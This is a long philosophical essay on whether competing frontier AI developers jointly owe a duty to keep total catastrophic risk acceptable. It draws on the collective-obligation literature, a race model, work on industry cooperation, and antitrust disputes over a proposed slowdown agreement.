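Collins asks each developer to help organize the group because she thinks the five can't jointly owe a duty until they can make decisions as a group. Philosophers call this the agency objection to group duties. The objection is that only an agent can owe a duty, and an unorganized group isn't an agent. If it fails, the five developers may already owe the public a joint duty to keep their total risk under 1%, even though no vote or office can bind them.

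### An ability without a duty

A weak version of the objection says that an unorganized group can't do anything, and so can't have a duty to do anything. Wringe points out in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* that someone with no money on them still has to repay a loan if they can go to the bank. Similarly, people who could organize can, in the relevant sense, do what they could do once organized. Wringe (2020) adds that "ought implies can" allows for things that people do together without forming an agent.

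Collins gives the stronger version in *Abilities and Obligations*, granting that unorganized groups have abilities but denying that they have duties. She imagines a path through a forest, which might be a chance gap in the plants or might have been worn down by thousands of people walking the same way at different times. We care which it was, and we can mark the difference by saying that the walkers were able to clear a path, although nobody organized them and none of them could have cleared it alone. The ability belongs to the group, she argues, because the result depends on how the walkers' acts fit together, because other walkers could have produced it, and because one ability explains it better than a long list of separate ones.

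The five identical developers seem to have this kind of ability, since each can make its share of a set of cuts that would reliably meet the limit.

Duties also guide decisions. When we demand that someone do something, or advise them to do it, we leave the decision to them. We make demands on adults, companies and states, but not on infants or volcanoes, and Collins infers that only something that can make decisions can have duties. Infants seem to have no duties at all, rather than duties they have an excuse for not fulfilling. Someone with an excuse usually still owes something, such as an apology or compensation, but an infant does not.

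She then has to show that unorganized groups can't make decisions. Suppose the heads of all five developers separately resolve that the industry will stay under 1%. That makes five decisions, each controlled by one company. If only four resolved it, we couldn't say the group had decided unless it had a rule that four were enough, and a group with such a rule would already be organized. Even if the companies debate and persuade one another, each still has the final say over its own conduct.

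Conditional promises are a harder case for Collins. In an example from the philosopher David Velleman, one person says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and another replies "Then I will". Between them, they have settled what both will do. Collins compares this to a driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does. Two people's decisions cause the turn, but the drivers haven't decided anything together. She accepts that the walkers, unlike the drivers, speak openly and answer each other, but she still denies that a series of messages is a decision just because it causes what people do.

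This is the least convincing part of her argument. The two walkers do seem to have decided to go for a walk. Her earlier account also treats three friends as a group agent when they talk until they agree on lunch. By that standard, five developers that publicly promised to cut if the others did, and regarded the matter as settled, might already be organized enough to have a duty. The agency objection would then apply only until they made those promises.

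It may not apply to them even then, because Collins limits her argument to very large groups, such as humanity or everyone who emits carbon. If aliens broadcast the command "halt climate change", no individual could use it directly in deciding what to do, because the task is far beyond any one person's powers. She allows that two people could more plausibly hold a duty jointly, and leaves the question open for small groups.

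A group of five companies is much closer in size to two people than to humanity. If the loudspeaker told five identical developers to "keep the total under 1%", each could work out that it should cut its own risk to 0.2%. If one developer were large and four were small, each would follow the division of the cut it preferred, and together they would miss the limit. The command could still guide them to negotiate. So the number of members seems to matter less than whether each member can work out what it should do from the demand on the group.

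### Who holds the duty, and who hears the demand

Wringe agrees that a claim about duty must be addressed to somebody who can act on it, but denies that that person or group must hold the duty. Suppose young children at the theatre ought not to make a lot of noise. Telling a toddler this is pointless, so we tell the parents. The parents then acquire a duty to keep the children reasonably quiet, not a duty to be quiet themselves.

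His political example is Germany in 1945. Perhaps the German people had a duty to hold Nazi officials legally liable for their crimes, although no German state existed to do it. No individual could hold anyone legally liable, but individuals could help to set up a state with proper courts. Similarly, the five developers could have a duty as a group to keep the total risk under 1%, while the requirement to act fell on each company separately. Each would have to do something suitably related to meeting the limit, such as cutting its own risk or helping to set up a joint body.

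Wringe admits that his view treats groups and individuals differently, since an individual both holds the duty and is the one to whom the demand is addressed. This doesn't trouble him, because groups and individuals differ in many other ways. He also admits it may be unclear which member has to do what. He replies that people in complicated situations often have to work out what their duties are, and that this doesn't make those duties indefinite. That is a good answer when a best plan exists and only has to be found. It is less convincing for developers of different sizes, because their shares seem to be unsettled, not just unknown.

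The theatre example may also support the other side. When a toddler shrieks during the play, few people think the toddler has breached a duty, though they may well think a parent who does nothing has. If developers as a group are like the toddler, the individual companies have all the duties, and "the group's duty" is just a name for what those duties aim at. Collins could accept this.

Blomberg and Petersson object to Wringe's separation of the group that holds a duty from those who receive the demand. The duties they are concerned with answer the question "what ought I to do?" or "what ought we to do?", so whoever has one should be able to ask that question and act on the reasons behind the answer. If only the companies can do that, Wringe's group has a duty that it can never deliberate about or act on.

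### Deliberation by the members

Blomberg and Petersson therefore say that the members together hold the duty and are also the ones to whom the demand is addressed. Each member can ask what "we" should do, so nobody else has to reason on the group's behalf.

Blomberg had already defended this idea with an analogy. In it, you live on a desert island and have to help a man in the water stay afloat, again and again, for a week. No single decision can keep him afloat all week, but you have a duty to do so. That duty can guide what you do today, although today's you and Thursday's you don't combine into an additional agent. Blomberg thinks a group's duty can guide its members in the same way. Collins objects that memories and intentions connect the days of one person's life, whereas nothing similar connects the members of an unorganized group. She also says that she could deliberate from her dog's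 point of view about what the dog ought to do, but this wouldn't give the dog a duty.

Her first objection is stronger. The dog can't act on her conclusions, but companies that ask what they should do together would also carry out the answer. The five developers have nothing that binds them all to one company's conclusion in the way that a promise you made yesterday binds you today.

In their later joint paper, Blomberg and Petersson set out two conditions that several agents must meet to have an obligation together. Each must be able to take the group's point of view in the situation at hand, and each must have at least a general ability to deliberate about what they ought to do together. Developers might meet the first condition. In the experiments that Blomberg and Petersson cite, people came to identify with a group because they belonged to the same community, faced a common fate or talked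 face to face. The heads of AI companies could easily talk face to face, though the experiments studied people, not companies.

Schwenkenbecher thinks that when people have a joint duty, each also has a duty to reason from the group's point of view. Blomberg and Petersson deny this, and hold that a group can have an obligation without any member having an obligation to contribute. They also think that obligations are always relative to a point of view, and that there is no neutral position from which to compare "what should I do?" with "what should we do?" On their view, oddly, a laboratory that asked only the first question could agree that the five ought to meet the limit and still question whether this had any bearing on its own plans.

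They are also wary of applying lessons from rescue cases to large, messy problems. In their burning house example, each rescuer knows who the other is, that both are needed, and what to do once they reach the right room. AI developers know who the others are, but they don't agree on what to do.

Demands on a group might also make sense without the group deliberating. Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, notes that we address a company as a single thing but a family in the plural, as in "Y'all owe me an apology!" He argues that a loosely structured group can be answerable to such demands if its members can jointly sympathize with others, act on that sympathy, and judge their own conduct with feelings such as guilt. None of these abilities requires a decision procedure, so his argument answers Collins's appeal to our practice of making demands. But it suits families and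 train passengers better than AI companies, because sympathy in Knudsen's sense involves emotion, and it is doubtful that companies have emotions.

### Acting for good reasons without a procedure

In her book on group duties, Collins gave a different argument that a duty-holder must be able to decide. To fulfil a duty, and not merely behave as it requires, you have to act for the reasons that justify it. She claimed that acting for those reasons involves making a decision, and that a group can make decisions only if it has a procedure for making them.

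Björnsson argues against both claims. He imagines Fara, who is destitute but never considers keeping a wallet that a stranger has left on the next seat. She seems to fulfil her duty not to take it, for the right reasons, without deciding anything. If we say that she decided unconsciously, then decisions can be so minimal that unorganized groups can make them too. Strangers on a beach might form a human chain to reach a drowning swimmer, each adjusting to the people next to them. They would save the swimmer because a life was at stake, without adopting any procedure.

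A procedure also doesn't guarantee that a group can decide quickly or reliably. Some parliamentary decisions take years and need confirmation after an election, while the strangers on the beach may settle on a plan in seconds. Björnsson asks why parliament's slow ability to decide should count when the strangers' quick one doesn't. Collins answers that a decision creates intentions and governs what the same agent does later. She says strangers can save a swimmer but have no shared mental life that a decision could belong to.

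Her later argument avoids some of this criticism. She no longer claims that fulfilling a duty always involves a decision, only that a duty-holder must be able to make decisions, as Fara obviously can. But Björnsson's point about the ease of organizing still applies, especially to companies that could set up a joint body in a few weeks.

He also thinks group duties can exist when nobody needs to coordinate. A small ferry would capsize if many of its passengers moved sideways at once, but they are all sitting quietly. They have a duty as a group not to capsize it, although no passenger has to organize the others. Similarly, if five developers each ran a risk of 0.1%, they might together have a duty to keep their total risk within the 1% limit without needing to coordinate. Collins says that the passengers also have individual duties here, which they perform by sitting still.

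As a compromise, Björnsson allows that perhaps only agents have basic duties, while groups have derived duties that depend on what morality demands of their members. Morality demands that the members care enough. Companies can care in his sense, because they can be disposed to notice what affects something and to spend resources on making it go well. A laboratory that monitors the industry's total risk and pays to reduce it would care in this sense.

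The compromise makes a group duty easier to accept, but also less significant. If the five developers' duty follows from what each of them ought to care about, then someone who knows everything about the individual companies can work out the group's duty. Björnsson replies that the relationship still matters morally, because something important would happen if every member met an ordinary moral demand. Collins can agree that the relationship matters without calling it a duty.

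### When every member has an excuse

People often blame unorganized groups. Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, describes people who blame their divorced parents for not keeping up a reasonable relationship, and people who blame voters for electing corrupt leaders. If some of this blame is fair, and a group deserves blame only if it has breached a duty of its own, then the agency objection is false.

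Niels de Haan's typology of responsibility and duty shows how to resist this conclusion. He distinguishes four types of responsibility, with four matching types of duty. Roughly, corporate responsibility belongs to a group agent, such as a single laboratory, and distributed responsibility belongs to members individually. Shared responsibility also belongs to members, but connects them with one another. Collective responsibility belongs to the unorganized group as a whole. De Haan denies that each type of responsibility requires a breach of the matching type of duty. A group can be responsible even though only its members breached duties, as in the case of the five dishonest risk reports.

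This explanation works only if somebody has breached a duty. It is harder to see how a group could be to blame when every member has an excuse, but that may depend on the excuses. Suppose all five developers underestimate their risks because they rely on a standard test that nobody had reason to doubt. Each has a good excuse, and so do the five together. Now suppose each says that it couldn't slow down because the other four would have raced ahead. This may excuse each developer separately, but it can't excuse the five together, because only their own conduct stopped them from slowing down. Chant's three gunmen are in the same position, since each keeps his gun raised for fear of the other two.

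So even if every member has an excuse of the second kind, there is still something the group could have done and didn't do. That doesn't show that the group is a suitable target for blame, because any penalty would fall on members who each have an excuse.

Regret may be more appropriate. In *What Can We Do?*, Wringe (2025) argues that people can fittingly feel a kind of collective regret about a harm that no agent, individual or collective, was in a position to prevent, as long as they could have formed a suitable collective agent. He takes this as evidence that groups that aren't agents can have obligations. Collins thinks regret is evidence against such obligations, because a group that can't decide leaves no regret or apology behind when it fails.

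If Wringe is right about the regret, Collins can't rely on its absence. She could still say that the members, who can decide, regret not doing what they could have done together, and that this regret requires only that they were jointly able to do it. That reading seems more cautious, since people can regret a missed opportunity without having had a duty to take it. But it makes the gunmen's failure sound like bad luck, when their own threats caused it, and Wringe's view better explains why that sounds wrong.

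### What one laboratory should do

The four views give similar advice to one of the five identical developers when all of them are running a 0.5% risk and rivals don't react to one another's cuts:

| View | What the laboratory should do | What has gone wrong if all five carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Each owes only its own best response | Cut to 0.2%, and propose a limit if that is likely enough to help | Each company has run too high a risk |
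| The group itself has the duty | Help the group to meet the limit, for instance by cutting to 0.2% and working towards a joint decision | The group has failed to meet the limit, and each company has failed to help |
| The developers hold the duty jointly | Cut to 0.2% as its share, and find out whether the others will do theirs | The five have breached a duty they hold together, and each has withheld its share |
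| Each has a duty to help organize | Take the steps that would help most, such as cutting to 0.2% and proposing a body that can bind all five | Each company has failed to take those steps, but nobody has breached a duty to keep the total under 1% |

On every view, this laboratory should cut its risk and talk to its rivals. The views differ on whether anyone breached a further duty concerning the total risk.

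The advice varies more when the developers differ in size. Suppose the large developer has stopped at 0.44%, which it considers its fair share, and the total is still about 1.2%. An individualist would tell it to cut further if this would do more good than harm, whether or not the result was fair. On the joint view, it must try to agree on shares with the others before it can claim to have done its part. Collins would tell it to help set up a procedure for dividing the cut and, once it had committed to that procedure, to accept the outcome even if it lost the vote.

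These differences come from disagreement about how much a developer may presume about its rivals and whether it may settle its own share, not from the agency objection. Individualists, Schwenkenbecher and Collins all think that only agents can have duties, yet they give the large developer different advice. Wringe rejects that principle, but he and Collins would both tell the developer to help organize the group.

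The agency objection affects how a laboratory should describe a failure. If a laboratory cut its own risk to 0.2% and did everything it reasonably could to organize the others, but they refused, Collins and Wringe could agree that it had done its own duty. Wringe would add that the five laboratories together had failed in their joint duty.

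## Can the developers keep the total risk acceptable together?

Wringe can't say that the five laboratories together failed in a duty unless they could have done what it required. In the invented example, they could have done so if each had cut its risk to 0.2%. It is less clear that real developers could do anything similar.

Developers can keep their total risk acceptable only if their choices affect it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on choices such as how carefully a developer trains a model and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. Even if he is right, developers may be unable to keep the total within a limit, especially if some of the risk comes from companies outside the group.

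### Who belongs to the group

Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Six companies signed the White House accord. A longer list might include Chinese labs, companies that release open-weight models, and the suppliers of the chips they all need.

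Leaving a risky developer off the list doesn't remove its risk from the total. Suppose the five developers in the example reach an agreement, but other developers outside it each run a 0.5% risk:

| Developers outside the agreement | Total if the five cut to 0.2% each | What each of the five must cut to for a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | just under 1% | 0.2% |
| One | about 1.5% | about 0.1% |
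| Two | about 2.0% | almost zero |
| Three | about 2.5% | No cut would be enough |

With three outsiders, the total risk would still be about 1.5% even if the other five developers all shut down. The five would then have no duty to meet the limit, because they couldn't, though they might still owe the public a duty to keep their own combined risk down. All eight could meet the limit by cutting their risk to 0.125% each.

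The smaller group would probably find it easier to agree, but it could achieve less. Schwenkenbecher's definition of joint ability would support counting all eight, since some combination of their cuts would work. Pinkert's stricter test requires that people can easily get into a position where each knows what to do, and this is harder for companies in rival states to pass.

The developers don't need to settle who belongs to the group before they act. A developer looking for an excuse could leave out the Chinese laboratories and argue that an agreement would be useless, or include them and argue that an agreement is impossible. But five companies that can't meet the limit without others can still make a smaller agreement and try to bring the others in.

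Open-weight models make the timing of an agreement important. Their makers publish the trained parameters, so anybody can download and modify them, and no later agreement can recall the copies. Suppose a model already in circulation carries a 0.3% annual risk of catastrophe. The five developers would have to fit their own risks into the remaining 0.7%, or about 0.14% each. An agreement would therefore achieve more if the makers of open-weight models joined before releasing a dangerous model.

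Open models could also add developers to the group. Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, welcomed them because they remove "a significant barrier to entry for startups", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). This is good for competition, but some of those startups might become developers whose cooperation the others need.

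Chip suppliers don't train the most capable models, so they don't add a separate figure to the calculation. But they could make an agreement much more effective. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. A supplier could refuse to sell chips to a developer that broke the agreement or never joined it. The supplier is a little like Olivier, who has the fire extinguisher in the burning house example.

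On Collins's account, a supplier would have a duty to help if it could do so without an unreasonable burden. Kahn's argument may also apply, because a company that sells the equipment for dangerous work contributes to the danger. But a supplier earns more when developers race, so it may not be a willing member.

### The limit set by China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for pacing but warns that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. He therefore holds that democratic countries can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

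Suppose American laboratories are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. They can spend up to nine extra months on safety before the Chinese laboratories catch up. If they use six of those months this year, they will have only three left, unless they rebuild the lead or the Chinese laboratories slow down too.

The limit may leave plenty of room for ordinary precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly tenfold and estimates that concrete safety demands would reduce it by perhaps 1–2%. A tenfold advantage would still be about 9.8-fold after a 2% loss. But this doesn't show how many months American developers could lose and still stay ahead, because an advantage in computing power doesn't translate directly into time.

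In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it has to be and how long it has to last. Without answers, the limit is hard to apply, because any developer that wanted to stop slowing down could announce that the lead was used up, and its rivals would have no agreed way to check. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other national strength. If the United States wouldn't control it, reaching that point first is less valuable than Amodei's argument requires.

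More importantly, the limit applies when one part of the group acts while the rest carries on. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and the campaign group Pause AI asks for an international treaty that includes China. If Chinese laboratories slowed down at the same time, American ones wouldn't have to use up their lead, and the two sides could do more together than either could alone. Companies can't sign a treaty, but they could tell their governments that they would accept one and work on ways to verify it.

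### A model of the race

Even a fixed group of developers may fail to keep the total risk acceptable if each decides for itself how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how this happens.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams cause no disasters, whereas in the running example every developer adds its own risk.

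Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, teams don't know anybody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster at equilibrium is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

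More teams make this worse because each is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by cutting corners. Knowledge also makes it worse. If μ is 4 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | about 8% | about 33% |
| Everyone's capability | about 23% | about 45% |

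A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than a weak team winning. With five teams, halving the enmity lowers the three figures a lot, to 0%, about 4% and about 27%.

These patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capabilities, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make a disaster less likely because a weak team is less likely to win. For example, if μ is 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams but 0.5% with five. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

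AI developers are probably closest to the bottom row of the table, because they sell their systems and outsiders test them. Baasch said that every week one laboratory's system overtakes another's on some benchmark, and called it a blessing. Such close competition may well benefit customers, but in this model it makes the leader take risks.

The result about knowledge concerns knowledge of *capabilities*, so it doesn't count against Schwenkenbecher's advice to share evidence of danger. A developer can tell its rivals how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe without telling them how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

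The equilibrium describes what teams will do if they choose separately, but they may be able to do much better together. With five teams that know nobody's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.8. Since they all reduce safety equally, none gains an advantage, and each still has a one in five chance of winning. If they all chose complete safety, each would have the same chance of winning, there would be no disaster, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.16 to 0.2.

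The five teams can avoid disaster together, in the sense that some combination of choices open to them would prevent it. But once all five choose complete safety, any one of them can gain by being slightly less careful. They need an agreement that they have reason to keep, or some other reason to trust one another.

### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) try to work out when competing AI companies would cooperate on safety. They define cooperating as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defecting as failing to do so. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on research and products.

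Take two companies, and let p be the probability that the first gives to the second's cooperating. The first company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. It does better by cooperating when p*a* + (1 − p)*b* is greater than p*c* + (1 − p)*d*. This gives five factors that favour cooperation:

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High trust | The company thinks the other is likely to cooperate (p is high) |
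| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate (*a* is high) |
| Low exposure | A company loses little by cooperating alone (*b* is not too low) |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by defecting alone (*c* is low) |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both defect (*d* is low) |

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4. The company should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other will is above two in three. If something reduced its exposure, raising *b* to 2, the chance would only have to be above one in two. But if *c* rose to 12, the company would do better by defecting whatever the other did, so more trust would not help. The two developers that cared only about the total risk needed much less trust, a chance of just over one in eight, because neither could gain by racing against a careful rival.

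If all five developers promised to pause whenever one of them paused for safety reasons, exposure would fall, because a developer that paused would no longer lose its customers to the others. But a developer that had fallen behind might be tempted to pause just to delay the leaders. The five would therefore have to agree beforehand on what justified a pause and how to check that everyone had stopped.

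Askell and colleagues wrote when OpenAI had recently promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. Some of the obstacles to cooperation they expected have since become more pressing. They thought close competition between the leaders would make defecting more tempting. They also noted that companies have more reason to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, because they can build trust and retaliate against defectors, but that very rapid progress could make the race more like a one-time interaction.

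They offer two examples of industries that tried to regulate themselves. The US chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care, and the nuclear industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and helps companies share good practice. Observers generally consider the institute more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. If so, a regulator's backing might enable AI developers to keep an agreement that they couldn't keep by themselves.

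In this analysis, Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they acknowledge may be false. They also treat cooperation as all or nothing, but companies can invest more or less in safety, defect without meaning to, or disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

The five factors make cooperation more likely, but cooperation can be possible without them. If a joint duty requires only that some combination of actions would work, developers could have that duty even when all five factors are unfavourable. Likelihood matters more to Aas, who thinks a group has an obligation only if its members' readiness would make success likely enough. But developers can change several of these factors themselves, for instance by letting outsiders check their safety work. Distrust among rivals is therefore a poor excuse for a company that could easily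 make itself more trustworthy but doesn't.

### The lawsuit against the slowdown

Cooperation between competitors can harm the public. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem. The companies would all be better off keeping prices high, but customers benefit when they cut them. Antitrust law exists to protect that kind of competition, and an agreement to improve products more slowly can look much like an agreement to charge more for them.

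Four consumers took this argument to court on 18 September 2026, days after Amodei's first essay and his rivals' public replies. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the Northern District of California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. They want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

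The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers nationwide, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They say a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance. They also cite a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't claim the companies' safety concerns are fake.

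No court appears to have ruled by early December 2026, so it is still undecided whether the companies agreed to anything in the legal sense. The dispute resembles the one about Velleman's two walkers and their conditional promises. But a victory for the plaintiffs wouldn't refute Collins, because a court can find that several companies made an agreement without supposing that they have become one agent that can make decisions.

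It is also unclear how far the plaintiffs object to slower AI as such. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. A slowdown ordered by Congress could reduce the value of a subscription just as much as one the companies agreed on privately, so the plaintiffs' strongest complaint seems to be about who decides whether to slow down.

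### The request for an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between laboratories or at least enabled them with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Huamani reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. The plaintiffs now argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

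Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But the plaintiffs say that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency has required the companies to slow down.

Regulators were wary even before Amodei's essay. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but also wanted to make sure companies weren't breaking the rules on collaboration and sharing information (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

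Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was blunter in September. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, these companies are asking for barriers against new competitors. Ferguson described this as his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

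The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position from challengers, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 says the companies want a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they think the companies could hold safety talks with the right structure.

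Suspicion of such an agreement is reasonable because it could both reduce risk and protect profits. Five developers that agreed to cut their risks to 0.2% might also agree that no sixth company should be allowed to start. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually means less danger, so even a sincere argument for safety can favour the companies already in the race. But a company's interest in a proposal doesn't make the danger any smaller.

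Several lawyers think the companies can do a lot together without an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Another expert thought that an organization that sets technical standards might work within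 existing law.

They disagreed about how courts should treat safety benefits. One expected that the "rule of reason", under which courts examine an agreement's actual effects on competition, could handle legitimate cooperation. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety.

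Whether developers can keep the total risk acceptable together probably depends on what they agree to do. They could share a method for testing whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon without slowing anybody's products. An agreement to train less powerful models would directly limit competition and be much harder to defend. But developers may need the second kind of agreement if better safeguards can't reduce the total risk enough.

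### Does a legal bar remove the duty?

Even if US law forbids the developers from agreeing on a joint slowdown, they may still be able to slow down together, because people can usually do things that the law forbids. A driver can go through a red light, and may even be right to when taking a dying passenger to hospital. So a legal ban isn't enough to show that the developers are unable to slow down together and therefore have no duty to. It would expose them to penalties, and perhaps affect whether it is right for them to make such an agreement.

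The cost could be large if the companies had to pay treble damages to millions of subscribers. On Collins's account, this might make some steps unreasonably expensive. Schwenkenbecher would ask whether the cost was an undue burden on each company, given the harm the companies could prevent. A company could also have a moral reason to obey the law even when it could afford the penalty, especially because antitrust law protects people who have no say in what the companies agree to. These considerations could outweigh a duty to make a private agreement.

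They wouldn't outweigh a duty to ask for permission, which is lawful and easy. Like Wringe's borrower, who can go to the bank, developers that could get legal permission by asking can't treat its absence as a fixed obstacle. Aas's account leads to the same conclusion, because being ready to act together includes removing obstacles where possible. On both accounts, a company that says it would slow down if the law allowed, but never asks the government for permission, hasn't done enough.

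The duty to ask for permission also limits what developers may ask for. They may ask to do whatever is necessary to keep the total risk acceptable, such as comparing risk estimates or dividing up a cut under a regulator's supervision, but not to fix prices or keep out a careful newcomer. Developers could answer some of Ferguson's suspicion by asking for a waiver that expires, covers only named subjects and lets officials attend the talks. If a company insisted on a broad exemption when a narrow one was enough, and the government refused both, the company would be partly to blame.

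If the government refused, the developers could still lawfully reduce the total. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, so each company could decide by itself to cut its own risk. That would be enough for the five identical developers, as long as each worked out its share and rivals didn't respond by taking more risk. The large developer and the four small ones would still have to settle who cuts by how much. Without permission to negotiate, they would need a regulator to set the shares, and they could lawfully ask for one together.

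## What a developer owes when others may not do their part

A developer can cut its own risk without anyone's agreement, but its rivals may carry on unchanged. Philosophers disagree about what it owes in that case. It may have to do its share whatever the others do, or only if enough of them do theirs. It may have to do more than its share, to make up for those who refuse. Or perhaps shares don't matter, and it should do whatever has the best results given that others refuse.

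A rule of doing one's share whatever others do works well for the five identical developers, because if one refuses, cuts by the other four still bring the total risk down to about 1.3%. But the rule backfires for the two racing developers, because the total risk rises if only one of them is careful.

Making the duty conditional on others doing their part causes a different problem, which Aas illustrates with a towing company. If the owner hasn't provided anywhere to put the cars, the driver has no reason to hitch one up. But suppose nobody at the company cares about the job, so nobody does their part or checks whether the others would. Under a purely conditional rule, none of them owes anything, just because they are all lazy. Aas proposes a duty to be ready to act when others will, but a developer that is ready still has to decide how much to do in the meantime.

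### Fair shares

Liam Murphy gives the best-known argument against having to do extra when others don't do their part. In his 2000 book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, he treats the duty to help people as a project that everybody shares. Your share is the sacrifice you would have to make if everyone did what they should. When others refuse, you must still do as much good as you can, but you don't have to sacrifice more than your share. Suppose 2% of every rich person's income would be enough to end extreme poverty. On Murphy's view, a rich person who gives 2% has done enough, even if hardly anyone else gives anything.

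In *The Life You Can Save*, Peter Singer replies with a case in which ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults, including you, are nearby. You and four others each pull out a child, but the other five adults walk away. Singer thinks it would clearly be wrong to let the remaining children drown because you had already done your share. Murphy accepts that his own principle doesn't require a second rescue, and suggests that we are shocked by the callousness of anyone who could walk away at that point.

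Other philosophers disagree about whether people who have done their fair share must also do the shares of those who haven't. David Miller argues that justice can't require this. Anja Karnein thinks they must. She agrees that this is unfair to them, but says the unfairness is between those who complied and those who didn't, and the people in need shouldn't suffer for it.

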